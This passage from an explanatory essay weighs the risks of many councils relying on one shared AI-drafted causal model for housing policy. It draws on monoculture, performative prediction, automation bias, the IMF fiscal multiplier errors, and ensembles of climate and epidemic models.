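Similarity of meaning could still matter for drafting, since models that think of the same ideas might suggest the same causes. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models' answers to open-ended requests had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any answers to the same request will resemble each other. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still exceeded the original paper's threshold of 80% similarity. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and 80% of the answers they collected also mentioned a river. But a different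 prompt made the answers more varied, and neither team compared the models with people, who might also often choose a river. Neither study tested causal diagrams. If models' diagrams are similar too, 300 councils that each use their own AI-drafted model might in effect be relying on a single public model without having chosen to.

A shared model can do harm even when it is more accurate than the alternatives. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for hiring. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, choosing one after the other in random order, and only one applicant is good. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal chance. A shared algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time.

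If the firms use their own evaluators, one of them hires her 88% of the time. The first firm picks her 60% of the time, and when it doesn't, the second firm's separate ranking puts her above the other remaining applicant 70% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, and one of them hires her only 85% of the time. Each firm would still choose the algorithm. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm hires her 42.5% of the time with it and 40.5% without it. If the rival doesn't, the figures are 50.5% and 44%.

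Councils don't compete for one good applicant, so this result doesn't carry over directly to housing. Even in hiring, the loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in the markets it models, a shared algorithm seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms can hold more information than one, but point out that someone could combine them into a single ensemble that does at least as well. They leave open whether this is practical. A public model could likewise be a published set of rival models instead of one equation.

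### What the model leaves out

People who share a model also tend to focus on the same few quantities. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes how foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began to represent a forest by the timber it would yield. The model left out undergrowth, dead wood, insects and soil fungi, as well as the villagers who gathered food and firewood. Foresters then planted forests to match the model, in rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew very well, partly because it drew on soil the old forest had built up. In the second or third generation, spruce yields fell by 20% to 30% in many places. Because each generation took decades to grow, the method had spread widely before anyone could see the damage.

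The forestry case shows that leaving something out of a model can do harm, but not how often it does. In *Escape from Model Land* (2022), statistician Erica Thompson argues more generally that a model's results hold in "model land", where all its assumptions are true, and that somebody has to judge how far they apply outside it. Running the same model more times can't supply that judgement. Carlson similarly warns, in an essay for the Topos Institute, of harm outside what public models cover.

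In the town example, suppose an association of councils publishes only model A because it is the more probable of the two. A council considering 10% more homes then sees a forecast that rents will fall 10%, twice its target. The forecast leaves out the 27% chance that rents will fall only 2% and the council will have wasted £10 million. The council also sees no value in a second pilot, which would be worth up to £1.7 million to a council that knows of both models.

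The association could also publish model B and list the outcomes both models leave out, such as daylight and the departure of older residents. A written model makes this list easier to compile because readers can check which variables appear, but they still have to judge which missing variables matter.

### When people act on a forecast

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) explains that publishing a forecast is itself an intervention when people rely on it. They adapt to the prediction, whereas Lucas was concerned with people who adapt to a policy.

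Suppose model A is right about building, and the council publishes a forecast that its plan will lower rents by f%. For each point of the forecast fall, investors cancel homes amounting to 0.5% of the town's stock. Rents then actually fall by

10 − 0.5f

If the council forecasts a 10% fall in rents, they fall by 5%. If it corrects its forecast to 5% for the next such plan, investors cancel fewer homes and rents fall by 7.5%. With further corrections, the fall is 6.25%, then 6.9%, and eventually settles at 6.7%, where the forecast matches what happens after investors respond to it.

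Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this performative prediction in 2020 and gave it a general form. Let θ be the model's settings and D(θ) the distribution of outcomes once people have responded to that model. The model is performatively stable if its settings are the best fit to the outcomes it produces:

θ = the θ′ that minimizes the average loss of θ′ on data from D(θ)

Repeated refitting provably leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the forecast. In the example, the response has to be less than one point for each point forecast. If investors cancelled 1.2% of the stock per point, a forecast fall of 10% would produce a 2% rise. Forecasting a 2% rise would then produce a 12.4% fall, and the errors would keep growing. A forecast fall of 4.5% would come true, but the council would never reach it by changing each forecast to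 match the last result.

According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can be well calibrated on outcomes it influences and still have the worst possible expected loss. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the probability that the forecaster announces. A forecaster who always announces 50% and one who always announces 100% are both perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. Because lower scores are better, a system trained to minimize its score would learn to announce 0% or 100%, whether or not the resulting outcomes were good for the people affected. LawZero's consequence invariance is meant to remove this incentive.

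The best-known real case concerns options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a theory of what options should cost in 1973, the year a large options exchange opened in Chicago. At first, market prices often differed from the theoretical ones. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that traders carried printed sheets of the theoretical prices, bought options that looked cheap by comparison and sold ones that looked expensive. Their trades pushed market prices towards the theoretical ones, and within several years the two matched closely.

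*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) sets out MacKenzie's distinctions. Performativity is generic if people merely use a model, effective if using it changes what they do, and Barnesian, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if using it makes the world more like the model. The options case is hard to classify with certainty because trading also became cheaper and faster in those years, as the theory assumes, so prices might have moved towards its predictions anyway. The close match between prices and the theory ended with the stock market crash of October 1987. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the theory implies. A public model may therefore pass every test for years partly because people use it, and then fail when their behaviour changes.

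### Losing judgement and evidence

Someone has to notice when a model fails, and people who rely on AI advice often don't. In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it.

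Expertise doesn't remove it either. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, while those who received correct advice scored 85%. The trial was small and used invented patients, and neither experiment tested an explicit model whose assumptions people could read. Reading the reasons may not help much. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

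People may also lose skills they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When doctors there worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the fall.

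There is less evidence that such effects change what whole communities believe. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on Metaculus had moved towards language models' opinions after ChatGPT appeared. He found none beyond what new information would explain, but his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues argue that AI systems learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and learn them again from what those people write. They prove that, in a mathematical model, this feedback leads a community to settle on a false belief if its members and the AI trust one another enough. They also report sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of conversations after new versions of GPT came out. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can change how people write for other reasons, and less diverse conversations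 don't necessarily reflect false beliefs.

The feedback works by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose one study gives model A odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. Three councils ask an AI system about model A and publish reports that favour it. If the developers train the next version on these reports, and it counts each as a new study of equal strength, the odds rise to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. That is a probability of 84%, although nobody has collected more data.

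Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) conjectured more broadly in *Nature* that researchers who rely on AI will favour the questions and methods that suit it, and mistake this narrower range for everything worth studying. Scientists might then produce more results and understand less. Messeri and Crockett based this warning on research in anthropology and psychology, and did not measure whether it has happened.

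Shared reliance can also prevent evidence from appearing. Suppose all 300 councils consider the plan to add 10% more homes, and the same model is right in every town. Each plan gains £5 million if model A is right and loses £10 million if model B is. If every council follows model A at once, together they gain £1.5 billion or lose £3 billion, with an expected gain of £285 million.

If ten councils go first and the others wait, the others can see which model was right. Together, the councils still gain £1.5 billion if it is model A, but lose only £100 million if it is model B. Apart from the cost of waiting, the expected gain rises to almost £1.1 billion. A public model could help arrange this because the councils would already have a common way to record results. They would still have to agree that most of them should wait.

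The opposite mistake is harder to discover. If the councils all follow model B when model A is right, none of them builds, and no town produces the data that would show the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that a single hiring algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of applicant and so learns little about the others.

### Who may change the model

Publishing a model's code doesn't give everyone the power to contest it. A tenants' group that thinks newcomers will take most of the new homes, for example, needs to be able to run the public model with its own figure, find evidence for that figure, and submit the results and evidence to someone who has to give a reasoned reply. If a builders' association pays for the model and appoints its editors, the tenants may only be able to run it.

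In Britain, the Industry Act 1975 required the Treasury to keep a computer model of the economy that members of the public could run with their own assumptions for a reasonable fee. This let outside economists test what the official model implied, but the Treasury still decided which version to use.

Making the model easy to change also exposes its editors to lobbying, because altering one number alters 300 housing plans, and anyone with a stake in those plans has a reason to push for a change. The editors could publish the evidence for each change and show how it would have changed past forecasts. They could also keep old versions available and publish well-supported dissenting versions alongside the official one. AI systems could help a small group write and test a dissenting version, but if the editors use the same system, its errors may affect both versions.

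### The underestimated fiscal multipliers

Economic policy after the financial crisis shows how long a shared assumption can go unexamined. From 2010, many European governments cut spending and raised taxes to reduce their deficits. To forecast the effect on growth, economists needed the fiscal multiplier, which is how much output falls for each euro of cuts or new taxes. In October 2010, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a study of past deficit reductions in rich countries. It found that spending cuts and tax rises worth 1% of a country's output typically lowered output by about 0.5% within two years, which implies a multiplier of about 0.5.

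Most of those cases came from years when central banks could offset some of the harm by cutting interest rates. By 2010, rates were already near zero, and many countries were reducing their deficits at the same time. A forecaster who still used 0.5 was applying a relation outside the conditions that had produced it. The council would be doing the same if it relied on a good record at 1% to justify building 4%.

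Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh tested this in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013). They took forecasts that the IMF had made for 26 European economies in the spring of 2010 and fitted the equation

growth minus forecast growth = α + β × planned deficit reduction

If the forecasters had used the right multiplier, the size of the planned cuts would not predict their errors, and β would be about zero. Blanchard and Leigh found a β of about −1.1. For each extra 1% of output that a country planned to cut, it grew about 1 percentage point less than forecast over two years. If the assumed multiplier was 0.5, the true one was around 1.5. A country that made cuts equal to 3% of its output would have expected to lose 1.5% of output but would have lost about 4.5%.

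The *Financial Times* reported that an early version of the result depended heavily on Greece and Germany. Blanchard and Leigh replied that the result held when they excluded unusual countries and allowed for earlier debts and banking problems. The relation was weaker for forecasts made later in the crisis, either because forecasters had learned or because the multiplier had fallen.

The European Commission had a different objection. It found that the relation largely disappeared once it accounted for interest rates on government debt, which had also risen sharply in the countries with the largest cuts. Whether it was right to account for them depends on the causal diagram. If frightened lenders caused both the cuts and the weak growth, the analyst should account for interest rates. But if the cuts weakened growth, and weak growth then frightened lenders, accounting for interest rates hides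 part of the cuts' effect. The forecast errors alone can't show which diagram is right, and both may be partly right.

According to the IMF's own 2013 review, its programme for Greece initially assumed a multiplier of only 0.5. The programme expected output in 2012 to be 5.5% below its 2009 level, but it was 17% below. The multiplier explains only part of the gap, because Greece also went through a political crisis and a run on its banks. Blanchard and Leigh added that their result didn't settle whether governments should have cut their deficits, since a country that can't borrow may have no choice.

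Blanchard and Leigh found a similar pattern, of varying strength, in forecasts by the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a private company. The error therefore didn't come from a single public model, and having several forecasters had not protected governments. The forecasters hadn't published the multipliers they used, so Blanchard and Leigh had to infer the error from the results. If each forecast had come with an explicit model, critics could have questioned the 0.5 in 2010, though they might still have met resistance. In February 2013, Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, wrote to finance ministers that the debate had "not been helpful" and risked eroding confidence.

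### Publishing several models together

Climate scientists have long used rival models openly. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1995, research groups run their own models with the same assumptions about greenhouse gases and publish the results in a common format. About 50 groups took part in its sixth round. Anyone can see how far the models disagree and look for the reasons.

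Climate modeling groups borrow code and ideas from one another, so their models are only partly independent. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 climate models were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. Averaging the models can also give a misleading result. In the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, several models projected faster warming than past temperatures and other evidence supported. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change therefore combined the models with that evidence in its 2021 report instead of relying on their simple average.

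Epidemiologists do something similar through hubs such as the one that Google's team competed against. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared 27 models' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the US with an ensemble of all eligible models. The ensemble was more consistently accurate than the individual models, which varied a lot. In another American hub, groups estimate the effects of interventions, such as how faster vaccination would change the number of cases. In spring 2021, six groups modeled the same four scenarios and projected a sharp fall in cases by July. Cases rose that month instead, as the more infectious Delta variant spread. The scenarios hadn't included Delta, and using six models couldn't make up for that omission.

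Paying for several independent models also leaves less money for each. Suppose the 300 councils can pay for one excellent model with a typical error of 6 points, or for ten cheaper ones with typical errors of 10 points each. The average of the ten is typically off by 3.2 points if their errors are independent, but by 8 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The ten models are the more accurate choice only if the correlation is below about 0.29.

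To get below that figure, the councils would have to pay for models that really differ. One team might work from tenancy records and another from interviews with builders, without seeing each other's drafts. The councils could still require common definitions and a common format for results, so that they could compare forecasts without making the models alike. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring how often models err together on a small set of cases with trusted answers, and the councils could use towns where the effect of building is already known. Such towns are scarce, however, and with 12 of them, a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. The councils would therefore have to decide how much to spend on making the models independent before they knew whether the spending was working.
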